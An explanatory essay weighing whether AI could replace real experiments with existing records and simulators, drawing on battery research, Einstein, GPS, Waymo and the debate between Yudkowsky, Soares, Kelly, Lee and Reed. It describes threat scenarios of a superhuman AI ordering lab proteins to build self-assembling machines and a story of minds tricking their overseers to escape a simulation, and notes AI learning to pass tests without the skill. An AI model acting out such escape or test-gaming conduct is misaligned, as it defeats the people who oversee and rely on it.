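# Can AI Replace Real-World Experiments with Existing Records and Simulated Environments?

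## What experiments provide and what might replace them

An experiment is a procedure in which a researcher sets something up, changes part of it on purpose and measures what follows. Experiments limit the pace of much of science and engineering, because cells need days to grow and metals need months to corrode. Artificial intelligence has made the thinking involved in research easier, which raises the question of whether it could also replace some experiments. A capable enough system might work out an answer from existing laboratory results. It might also practise in a simulation and so spend less time in a wet lab, where people handle physical, chemical or biological materials. Some writers expect AI to make most new experiments unnecessary, while others expect new measurements to keep limiting the pace of research.

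An everyday engineering problem shows what is at stake. A battery maker wants its cells to last longer and has 100 candidate additives to choose from. In a lithium-ion cell, lithium moves between two electrodes through a liquid called the electrolyte. An additive is a small dose of some other chemical in that liquid, often about 1% by weight. A good one breaks down during the first few charging cycles and leaves a protective layer on the electrodes, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Do batteries need medicine?*

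The obvious method is to build cells with each of the 100, charge and discharge them until they wear out, and choose the best. This works, but it is slow, and assembling the cells faster doesn't help much. *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that mixes an electrolyte, assembles a coin-sized cell and starts the test in about four minutes. It can load 48 cells in roughly 200 minutes, but the cells then need about six days of cycling, even for a fairly short test. The team names long-term evaluation as the main bottleneck. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single life test can take years for the large cells used in cars.

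### What a test supplies

Philosophers of science have identified many roles for experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) includes testing theories, exhibiting new phenomena and suggesting what form a theory should take. It adds that one experiment may play several of these roles at once. Four roles matter most when trying to replace experiments.

One use of experiments is to separate rival hypotheses. Francis Bacon believed that a "crucial experiment" could by itself determine which of two hypotheses was correct. Real cases are usually messier, but researchers can still create a situation in which the two explanations predict different things. Wang, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven design of electrolyte additives supporting high-performance 5 V LiNi0.5Mn1.5O4 positive electrodes*, faced such a choice while searching for additives for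 a high-voltage battery. Their cells lost capacity with age, which could have happened because the positive electrode material had worn out or because lithium had become trapped elsewhere in the cell. They took out the aged positive electrode, paired it with fresh lithium and cycled it very slowly. If the material had worn out, its capacity would have stayed low. Instead, the electrode delivered more capacity than it had in its last slow test inside the old cell, which pointed to lost lithium as the main cause. Knowing the main cause helps chemists decide what kind of additive to look for.

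Experiments also provide the values of unknown quantities. Chemistry may be enough to predict that an additive will form a protective film, but someone still has to find out how many extra cycles the film adds, and the differences can be small. The best additive pair that Wang and colleagues found left their cells with a capacity of 95.5 milliamp-hours per gram, about 4% more than the 91.9 for the plain electrolyte. Capacity varies even between cells with the same recipe, by about 1.2% after 50 cycles in the 40 cells that Lee and colleagues had their robot build for a consistency check.

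Experiments also reveal failures that nobody foresaw. Dalhousie University's *Dal researchers' chance discovery could help extend battery life* (2023) describes how Michael Metzger and his colleagues investigated why idle lithium-ion cells lose their charge. They opened some cells that they had kept at different temperatures and found that the electrolyte had turned bright red. They then put cells with a common electrolyte into ovens at four temperatures. The liquid stayed clear at 25 °C, but turned light brown at 55 °C and blood red at 70 °C. Chemical analysis led them to the tape that holds the electrodes together. Its plastic, which is also used in drinks bottles, was breaking down into a molecule that shuttles between the electrodes and drains the battery while it sits unused. A program that ranks 100 additives by their molecular structure could not have exposed this fault, because it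 does not include the tape.

The last job is to confirm that a design works. Once the Dalhousie team knew the cause, they could easily guess that a more stable plastic would help, but they still had to find out whether it worked in a battery and how well. Dalhousie University (2023) later reported that polypropylene tape cut self-discharge by up to 70% and lengthened battery life by up to 10%. Unlike the other three jobs, confirmation comes at the end and concerns one finished design, so it needs far fewer tests than a search does.

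### Watching, intervening and keeping records

Observation means watching what a system does on its own, while an intervention is a deliberate change to it. Suppose the battery maker goes through its warranty returns and finds that cells with additive A outlast cells with additive B. A may be the better additive, but the maker may also have used A in its expensive model, which already had better electrodes. To isolate the additive's effect, the maker can intervene by building two batches that differ only in the additive and comparing how long they last.

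Interventions also help people trust their instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with this point and gives the example of someone who injects fluid into a living cell under a microscope. If the cell changes shape as expected, the observer has more reason to trust both the microscope and the image.

An experimental record describes the setup of a past experiment, what the experimenters changed and what they measured. Because it records an intervention, it preserves evidence about cause and effect. An AI system that reads such records is therefore better placed to infer causes than one that has only warranty returns. It is still limited by coverage, the extent to which existing records include cases like the one in question.

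Existing records in chemistry can cover less than they appear to. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, found that swapping a single component of a lithium-metal battery's electrolyte could abruptly change the cell's life, with everything else the same. A record of one electrolyte may therefore be a poor guide to how a chemically similar one will perform. They also complain that researchers frequently neglect failed results, which would be especially useful for training a model, and that differences in cell design and test conditions often make published results impossible to compare.

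### Three proposed substitutes

The battery maker could try to infer the answer from past records. Other laboratories may have tested 40 of the 100 additives in other batteries, for other reasons, and a careful reader could work out from their results which ones suit this battery. Zhang and colleagues show how much old data can contribute. They trained their system only on public records of small cylindrical cells, then used it to predict the life of 123 large flat cells with more than 20 times the capacity, including cells with newer electrode materials. The average error was 7.2%, but the system also needed new data from the first 50 charging cycles of 51% of the cells.

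Another option is outcome prediction, which means stating an experiment's result before anyone runs the experiment or reveals the result. It overlaps with inference from records, since a predictor has to learn from something, but a prediction is a specific claim that anyone can check later. Wang and colleagues tested 28 additives and additive pairs, trained a statistical model on the results, and used it to predict the performance of 125 untested pairs. Argonne National Laboratory estimated that testing all 125 would have taken about four to six months. The researchers built only the six most promising. Three did well, including the project's best performer. The other three were much worse than using no additive. One pair left the cells with about half the capacity they had with the plain electrolyte, and another had nearly four times the electrical resistance.

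The size of the model's errors explains this mixed result. Its capacity predictions were off by an average of 10.5 milliamp-hours per gram on test results the team had held back from training, while the winning pair beat the plain electrolyte by less than four. A model with errors that large can help a chemist choose what to test, but it can't confirm which candidate is best.

Often the maker doesn't need exact values, only the right order. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Take four additives, with a model's ranking next to the order that the laboratory finds:

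| Additive | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For *n* items without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1), so here it is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The score is high even though the model ranked the wrong candidate first. It would also have been 0.8 if the model had ranked A and B correctly and swapped C and D. A high correlation is therefore more reassuring to a maker who plans to test the top 20 candidates than to one who plans to manufacture the top candidate untested.

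The remaining substitute is to practise in a simulated environment. This requires a world model, which predicts what happens after a given action. If the action is "add 1% of candidate 37 and run 200 cycles", the world model returns the state of the cell afterwards. An AI system can then learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn a higher score become more likely. Here the score could be the simulated lifetime of the cell. The system tries additives and doses thousands of times, using only computing time. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) lists the search for better charging schedules as a related use in battery research.

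A world model's limits depend heavily on whether it is built from known equations or learned from data. The equations of quantum mechanics, for instance, let chemists estimate how readily a molecule gives up an electron. *Functional Electrolyte Additives*, a review of the field, explains that this is useful because an additive meant to protect the positive electrode should react there before the surrounding solvent does. Simulating a whole battery over years of use is much harder. Zhang and colleagues note that scientists still dispute how batteries degrade, so nobody has a complete set of equations for such a simulator. Learning a simulator from data requires no agreed theory but brings back the problem of coverage.

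Either kind of simulator will make errors. Averaging over many runs reduces noise but not bias. If a simulator consistently overestimates how well one family of additives performs, more runs won't correct the error, and a system trained in that simulator will learn to favor that family.

In a text-based simulated environment, actions and their results appear as words or code, produced by fixed rules or by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey these environments in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* and distinguish two ways of using a language model. The model can serve as the environment, generating what happens next from the current state and the action. Or it can write a program that simulates the environment, so that the same action always gives the same result and people can inspect the rules. They recommend the program where someone can state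 the rules exactly, as in a board game or a software tool, and the language model where the situation is too open-ended for that. Most of the environments in their survey are websites, software and games, though some represent physical settings such as households. For the battery maker, the language model would have to write a believable lab report on candidate 37, which could still be false.

### Fewer experiments, one experiment or none

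People who say that AI can replace experiments may mean different things. The weak claim is that research needs fewer experiments. The battery maker lets AI discard most of the 100 additives and tests the rest, perhaps in several rounds, with each round's results guiding the next. Battery research already provides good evidence for this claim. Hong and colleagues searched 720 possible electrolytes in three rounds, at 4.4% of their estimated cost of testing all 720 thoroughly, and found formulas that tripled the life of their test cells.

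In the middle form, experiments are needed only for final confirmation. AI selects one additive, and the laboratory builds a battery with it to check the prediction. The high-voltage search by Wang and colleagues fell short of this because they needed 28 tests before they could predict anything, and half of their final picks failed.

In the strong form of the claim, no new experiments are needed. The maker puts the chosen additive straight into production, and customers discover any problem like the tape.

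The weaker forms can reduce the number of tests, but only the strong form can take less time than a single test. Suppose a battery maker has 100 candidates, a life test takes three months, and the laboratory can test 20 candidates at a time. Testing all 100 takes five rounds, or fifteen months. If AI can discard 80 of them at the start, one round is enough and the work takes three months. If AI can pick the winner, the maker saves on materials and equipment, but the work still takes three months because that battery has to go through the full test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method would cut the time to evaluate 123 cells from 1,333 days to 33, which is a large saving but still leaves about a month of work.

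The three forms therefore imply very different speeds for the arrival of new capabilities, whether welcome or dangerous. Under the weak and middle forms, every new design still needs a physical test, so a technology that takes ten designs, each building on the last, needs ten tests in sequence. Those tests require a laboratory, materials and people to run them. Under the strong form, the pace depends on computing alone. Which form is true hardly matters for software, where a test may finish in seconds, but for something that takes months to grow or wear out, it could determine whether a capability arrives in weeks or in years.

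## The case that existing data and better reasoning can replace most experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one of the fullest arguments that a very capable AI would need few new experiments. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. A natural objection is that such an AI would have to wait for laboratory results like everyone else. They answer it on the book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

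Yudkowsky and Soares grant that even a civilization of brilliant minds that thought thousands of times faster than people would sometimes have to wait for a result. But they argue that those minds would notice that waiting was what held them up, and would work on shortening it. They think extra thinking can reduce the number of tests a project needs, or the time each one takes.

People already plan more carefully when trial and error is difficult. Software engineers can test a change easily, so they keep running programs that don't quite work and fix whatever is most broken. Space probe designers can't keep launching probes and fixing them, so they put great effort into getting the design right before launch. They also fit general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth if they later think of a new experiment. This is fair evidence that careful thought can replace trial and error,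 although probe designers work with unusually well-understood physics and test their hardware thoroughly on the ground.

### Six ways to save a test

Of the six methods Yudkowsky and Soares list, the most ambitious is realizing that earlier observations already contain the answer. They point to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Programmers can write such a simulator because physicists worked out long ago how objects fall and collide. Pavel Panchekha notes that Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion almost entirely in observations Tycho Brahe had collected. The best-known modern case is the prediction of protein structures from decades of stored laboratory results.

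A researcher can also look for a faster test that is about as reliable. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used a battery's first 50 charging cycles to predict its lifetime. Their system first had to learn from cells whose lifetimes were already known, so the fast test depended on slow tests that other people had run.

Another method is to run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and average the results. Random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so if one test is typically off by 10%, the average of 100 independent tests is typically off by about 1%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the tests share. If every test uses a cell without the tape that drained the Dalhousie batteries, they will all miss the fault, however many are run.

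One complicated test can also replace several simple ones if someone can separate the effects in the results. Suppose the battery maker wants to know what each of seven additives does and can build eight cells. A statistician would build one plain cell and seven cells with four additives each, choosing the mixtures so that every additive appears in four cells and any two appear together in exactly two. To judge an additive, the maker compares the four cells that contain it with the four that don't. Each comparison uses all eight cells, so the typical error is half what it would be if the maker built one plain cell and seven cells with one additive each.

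This analysis assumes that each additive has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. That is doubtful for batteries, because Hong and colleagues found that swapping one component can abruptly change a cell's lifespan. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast enough thinker to cope with much messier data than people can, and so to learn more from each test.

They also suggest building devices that experiment faster. An AI that needed many different drugs could order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time. It might also design a bacterium that follows instructions sent by radio, far faster than laboratory staff could. Both examples are speculative, and developing either bacterium would take experiments. Faster equipment also can't shorten delays that come from the material, such as the days of cycling that each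 battery cell needs after Lee and colleagues' robot has built it.

The last method is to build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. The AI takes its ten best hypotheses and designs a device that would work under all of them. This succeeds only if the true hypothesis is among the ten. A battery maker who had allowed for ten theories of how electrolytes age would probably still have used the wrong tape, because none of the theories would have involved the tape.

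Only two of these methods, finding the answer in old observations and designing for every possibility, eliminate the need for an experiment. The other four make experiments quicker or more informative, which supports the weak claim that research needs fewer of them. Defending the strong claim, that research needs no new experiments, requires showing that the first two methods work often.

### What Einstein already knew

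The main case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time caused by mass. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested it by having stars near the Sun photographed during a total eclipse, to measure how far the Sun bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares say that physicists waited eight years for this test and that the wait blocked no real progress, because the theory had already passed a test based on Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly with each orbit. Astronomers had found that it moved about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's theory accounted for the difference.

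Scientists gave this success less weight because the measurements were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to discount older measurements only because they are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. They have a point, since a measurement supports a theory equally well whether it came before or after, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. But the example still depends on people having made a long series of precise telescope observations.

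In the essay *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein relied on other data and barely used Mercury's orbit except to check his answer. Einstein began with laws that physicists already had, which summarized a great many earlier experiments. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a fixed speed of light, and the mass that makes an object hard to push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The new theory had to respect both facts, agree with his earlier special theory of relativity, and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein worked out what sort of law nature seemed to follow and used that to predict the next one. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein was "still data-driven" and used the data he had more effectively.

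Einstein's predictions about clocks are better evidence for the power of reasoning. Kaiser (2026) explains in *Secret Clocks*, a history of relativity's role in satellite navigation, that Einstein deduced from general principles that moving clocks run slow and that gravity also slows clocks. He published the first idea in 1905 and raised the second in 1907, when no observation had suggested either effect. Both predictions proved right decades later. Physicists found some of the first evidence for the slowing of moving clocks in 1938 and made the first widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect in 1959–60.

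Einstein's reasoning did go wrong on the way to the full theory. Yudkowsky originally wrote that Einstein made no mistakes that required further evidence to correct, but he accepted a commenter's correction on this point. From 1913 to 1915, Einstein gave up a principle that the final theory needed. He returned to it partly because his equations predicted only half of the movement they should have for Mercury. He needed data to expose the mistake, but the data already existed. The episode therefore supports the claim that old records can replace new experiments, but weakens the claim that reasoning can do without data.

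Einstein spent part of the eight-year wait still working out his theory. The eight years run from a 1911 paper to the 1919 eclipse, but he didn't finish the theory until 1915. Another comment under *Einstein's Speed* points out that his early figure for the bending of starlight was wrong. Expeditions that might have exposed the error failed for unrelated reasons, and he corrected it before one succeeded.

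Yudkowsky and Soares add that a more capable civilization with space flight could have tested the theory sooner, by comparing clocks on satellites for less than a day. A clock in a navigation satellite's orbit gains about 39 millionths of a second a day on a clock at sea level, a difference that an atomic clock can easily measure. In 1915, however, nobody had an atomic clock or a rocket that could reach orbit, and both took decades to develop.

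### Satellite clocks and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares also use satellite navigation as an example of a design that works whichever theory is true. Satellites in the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast the time from atomic clocks, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. If engineers ignored relativity, the errors would exceed 11 kilometers after a day. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the first satellites had two clock settings, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They take this to show that a civilization can sometimes prepare for both answers instead of finding out which is right.

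The physicist Neil Ashby, who worked on relativity in the early GPS program, gives a slightly different account in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System* (2002). Before the 1977 launch, people knew the satellite's clock would need a correction for relativity, but they weren't sure how large it should be or even in which direction. Engineers therefore built in an adjustable correction with enough range to cover every possibility. They then ran the clock in orbit for three weeks and found that it ran fast by 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the calculated value. Whitlock and McCaskill's *NRL GPS Bibliography* also records that the effect was measured first and then corrected.

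The engineers had thus moved the experiment to after the launch. This was still useful because they didn't have to launch a separate test satellite before building this one. They also started with plenty of data, since physicists had already measured both clock effects on Earth. Kaiser finds that few people involved doubted that relativity mattered, and that the long argument was over how to include it. The engineers were also uncertain about only one number, and an adjustable part could cover its possible values. Many design choices can't be adjusted this way. For example, a battery maker who doesn't know whether an additive helps or harms a cell must decide whether to include it before building the cell.

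The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, is a different kind of example, because technical improvements made measurement faster without replacing any of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that planners expected the project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. No existing record contained the sequence, so they still had to read it from samples of DNA.

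The overall saving was modest, at 13% of the time and 10% of the money. The last two years are more impressive, because they suggest that a team with the best methods from the start could have done most of the work in far less time. A faster-thinking team might have found those methods earlier, but it would still have had to test them in a laboratory.

### How little data an ideal reasoner needs

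Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim about data in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and spell out a message in binary. They stop after about four million signals, or a month and a half. Scientists spend years studying the pattern, and one of their two leading theories is that it shows a world with five dimensions of space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals and support that theory, and physicists gradually infer how objects in that world move.

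The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim aliens whose computer is simulating the human universe. Humanity pretends to be stupid, gets access to the aliens' internet and tricks someone there into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines that humanity can control. All this takes three days in the aliens' time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps only as a hypothesis under direct consideration rather than the leading one.

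The idea behind this comes from probability theory. A reasoner starts with many possible laws and gives the simpler ones more weight. Each observation then shifts weight toward the laws that predicted it. Solomonoff induction, the formal version, considers every law that a computer program could express and halves a law's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. Suppose law A takes 100 bits to write and law B takes 110. B's ten extra bits halve its weight ten times, so it starts with 1/1,024 of A's weight. If an observation is 2,048 times as probable under B as under A, B ends up with twice A's weight.

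Another essay by Yudkowsky, *Einstein's Arrogance*, shows how quickly evidence can rule out candidate laws. Each bit can halve the number of candidates, so about 27 bits are enough to pick out one law from 100 million. A test with only 20 bits, which a wrong law has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, would leave about 100 candidates. A few megabytes of video contain tens of millions of bits, far more than 27, but only bits that distinguish between the candidates count. Yudkowsky says in *That Alien Message* that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit unrelated to a question can't help to answer it.

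He uses the same arithmetic to defend Einstein, who had said he was certain of general relativity whatever the eclipse showed. To think of the right equations at all, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to distinguish them from all the others, and he probably had more than enough. Some readers of *Einstein's Arrogance* replied that he might have been lucky. Seventeen bits of evidence would narrow 100 million possible laws to about 760. If 760 physicists each backed a different one, one of them would be right, and people would remember that person as a genius. Yudkowsky answers in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein was right several times in a row, which is hard to explain by chance. But he also warns that historical accounts tend to favor the winners, and cites famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

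### Gravity from a falling apple

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, answered the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He agrees that an ideal reasoner would learn a lot from the first few images. From two images of a turning apple, it could work out that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third might reveal that the apple is speeding up. But he argues that further images quickly become less informative. Once the reasoner has established from 20 frames that the apple accelerates at a steady rate, the next frame adds almost nothing.

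The frames also fit many different laws. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract each other, the attraction could weaken with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, or with the cube. Over such a short fall, the difference would be too small to detect with a webcam.

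Preferring simple laws doesn't lead the reasoner to the true one, because the simplest account of the video is that things accelerate downward at a constant rate. To reach Newton's law, the reasoner has to suppose that there is an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. If the video shows two apples, they attract each other, but air currents completely hide the pull. The apples fall side by side without visibly moving toward each other, which seems to count against attraction between masses. Henry Cavendish measured such a force with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, in an enclosure that kept out the wind. More footage of apples can't substitute for his experiment, because the footage doesn't isolate the force.

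titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass in his post are computer-generated. The software that made them included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who inferred either theory from how those objects behaved would have been wrong.

Defenders of the webcam claim can reply that Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, while titotal mostly argues against the stronger reading that it would deduce the theory. They can add that Einstein's equations are short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved space, so a reasoner that had explored all of mathematics might not rank them far below Newton's. In three dimensions, an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance is also a natural guess, because anything that spreads out evenly from a point thins out at that rate. Real images also offer clues to physics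 besides motion, such as shadows and the bending of light in a water drop.

These answers make it plausible that an ideal reasoner's list of candidate laws would include the right one, but they don't show that the reasoner could identify it. An engineer needs to know which law is right before relying on one. If two laws predict exactly the same frames, observing those frames doesn't change the laws' relative probabilities.

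The defenders' best answer is that no real AI would have so little data. It could read everything people have published, including work on Mercury's orbit and Cavendish's balance. titotal concedes that a real system would be nowhere near as constrained as the one in his example. The argument then depends on what the existing data covers, and in particular on whether someone has already made the measurement that separates the remaining possibilities, rather than on how much a reasoner can extract from three frames.

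### From ideal reasoners to real ones

Solomonoff induction sets an upper limit on what anyone could learn from data, but no machine can reach it because that would require running every possible program, which takes unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *That Alien Message*, and would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its observations efficiently. The humans in his story are more realistic, but they have ten years to study each picture and half a billion years to carry out their escape. Much of their advantage also comes from reading some of the aliens' physics papers and learning more from the experiments in them than the aliens did.

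Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest claim about AI systems that someone might build. They accept that the need for experimental data may limit how fast an AI can act, but argue that the limit is probably much weaker than people assume. An AI would only have to learn more from existing results than human scientists have and waste fewer tests, which doesn't require ideal reasoning. Human scientists leave plenty of room for improvement, since none of them can read more than a small fraction of what others have published.

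How far such an AI could go depends on the kind of question. Einstein was looking for a short law, and Newton's theory, the main rival to his own, already disagreed with a published measurement. The battery maker already has the physical laws it needs, but it would be hard to simulate a whole battery and to know exactly what is inside it, down to the tape. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could run the simulation if it had a full description of the cell, but a real system would have to approximate, and could check its accuracy only against measurements of actual batteries.

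## The case that new experiments will still set the pace

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a clever enough mind can solve scientific problems just by thinking about them. His essay *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, was a response to people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to transform the world almost at once. In one scenario he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold and then emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on February 12, 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

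One of his reasons is that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the experiments that would explain it haven't been done. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His other reason is that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and intelligence can't speed up a cell's metabolism.

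These obstacles would slow an AI in different ways. The AI can sometimes get missing data quickly by running many experiments at once, but doing so doesn't speed up a process that is itself slow, such as aging in mice.

Kelly's argument about waiting is more convincing than his argument about data, since he can't know what remains unnoticed in existing results. Even the scenario he dismissed looks less absurd now that AI can predict the structures of natural proteins from stored laboratory results, though these predictions don't shorten the time researchers must wait for cells to grow.

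He also expects people to simulate cells one day, much faster than real cells live, but he says that testing those simulations will still take as long as the real process. A computer might simulate ten years of aging in an hour, but researchers without suitable old records would then need ten years to check the result. This objection weakens once researchers have checked a simulator, because they can then use it for many similar questions.

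### What the builders of a simulator need to know

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that for many problems people must collect real data before they can build a realistic simulator. He was answering a reader who said that the real world follows the rules of physics just as chess follows its own rules, so an AI could practise in a simulated world much as chess programs improve by playing against themselves. Lee replies that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game, whereas an AI that drives a simulated car well has solved a different and probably easier problem than real driving. The simulator's builders need data from real roads to bring the simulated problem closer to the real one.

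Lee's main example is an AI that designs a rocket by launching simulated ones. No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmers have to leave things out. To know what they can safely leave out, they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel might slosh around in its tank and push the rocket off course, or someone might order a part that can't stand the heat, or forget a step in the pre-launch checklist. A simulator could include any of these, but Lee argues that anyone who understood a failure well enough to simulate it could probably have avoided it in the real rocket. The dangerous failures are the ones nobody has thought of, and the programmers would probably overlook those too.

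This argument is convincing for anything the simulator leaves out, such as the forgotten checklist step or the tape in the Dalhousie batteries. It is less convincing for failures that arise when familiar parts interact. Programmers who include the laws of fluid motion and the rocket's steering system may see the fuel and the steering disturb each other in a way they never expected. Computers are good at working out such interactions, even when the programmers understood only the separate parts.

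Lee raises another difficulty that better physics can't solve. If China wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan, even a perfect simulator would need information about where Taiwan's troops are, whether its allies have secret weapons and how good morale is. An AI can't deduce such facts from first principles, and China can't stage practice invasions to collect data.

### A robot hand and a robot taxi

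Lee accepts that simulation works for simple mechanical tasks, and mentions a robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya and colleagues describe how they trained the controller, the program that moved the fingers, entirely in simulation. They knew their simulator was inaccurate, so they varied its settings, including the size of the cube and the amount of friction. Whenever the controller coped with one range of settings, their software widened the range. The controller had a good chance of handling the real hand because it had learned to handle thousands of slightly different simulated ones.

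The real hand succeeded on 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles and on 60% of attempts at scrambles that took 15 turns to undo. Ordinary software decided which faces to turn, so the controller only had to manipulate the cube. These are modest results for a single task, but they show that skill can transfer from an inaccurate simulator. The hand also kept working, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which they had simulated. Practising under varied conditions can therefore partly prepare a controller for situations that were not simulated.

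Driving is harder to simulate because it involves other people. By 2021 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee calculates that the simulated distance is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime, but he concluded that all this practice hadn't made the software superhuman. He acknowledged that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but said that unusual traffic patterns confused them, they had trouble following directions from police officers, and the driverless service didn't use freeways. He argued that Waymo would have to simulate a police officer's brain to accurately simulate the officer directing traffic.

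On city streets, that conclusion now looks out of date. According to Waymo's figures for five areas, its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. These are the company's own numbers, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo explains that the comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

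Waymo has done much worse on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company began driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. It also reports that three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone on November 5, and that one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic the next day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on November 11 and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo must prove that its system can reliably handle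 construction zones and emergency vehicles to get the ban lifted.

Lee had named two of these weaknesses, unusual traffic patterns and the police. The construction-zone failures also qualify his rocket argument. Waymo had known about the problem for months and had tried to fix it, so people can know about a failure without understanding it well enough to prevent it. Simulation may be most useful at that stage, when engineers know what to simulate but don't yet have a solution.

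It is hard to say how much of Waymo's progress on city streets came from simulation. The company used both simulated and real driving, and its driverless cars alone have now covered more than 13 times the real distance it reported in 2021. This fits Lee's view that a good simulator depends on a lot of real data. But the software could also have learned mostly in simulation, with the real miles mainly used to check the results. Testing these explanations would require training one version of the software without simulation and another without the later road data.

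### Practice in each field

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes an argument similar to Lee's, but about skills in general rather than just machines. He is responding to the forecast that an AI able to do AI research will improve itself inside a datacenter until it surpasses people at everything. Reed thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise. A datacenter offers plenty of practice at coding, but very little at managing a large company or judging which drone design would help an army most.

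Reed argues that developers mostly have the wrong kind of text. They have a lot of writing about most jobs but few step-by-step records of people doing them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can write good strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because a file of code is the work itself. He says learning more from each example wouldn't solve the problem, because many tasks have no relevant examples.

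Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice can't fill the gap. An AI in a datacenter would have to measure its progress with tests that it or its developers had written, and it could learn to pass the tests without learning the skill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He cites a coding benchmark on which software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions AI graders accepted. His other reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the data doesn't exist until people act. Millions of customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, and no simulator can include those choices before people make them.

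Research on human experts supports Reed's emphasis on feedback. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly despite long experience. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Sotala nevertheless expects that AI could improve substantially on people. Prediction has limits, since small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, but nothing suggests that humans are close to them.

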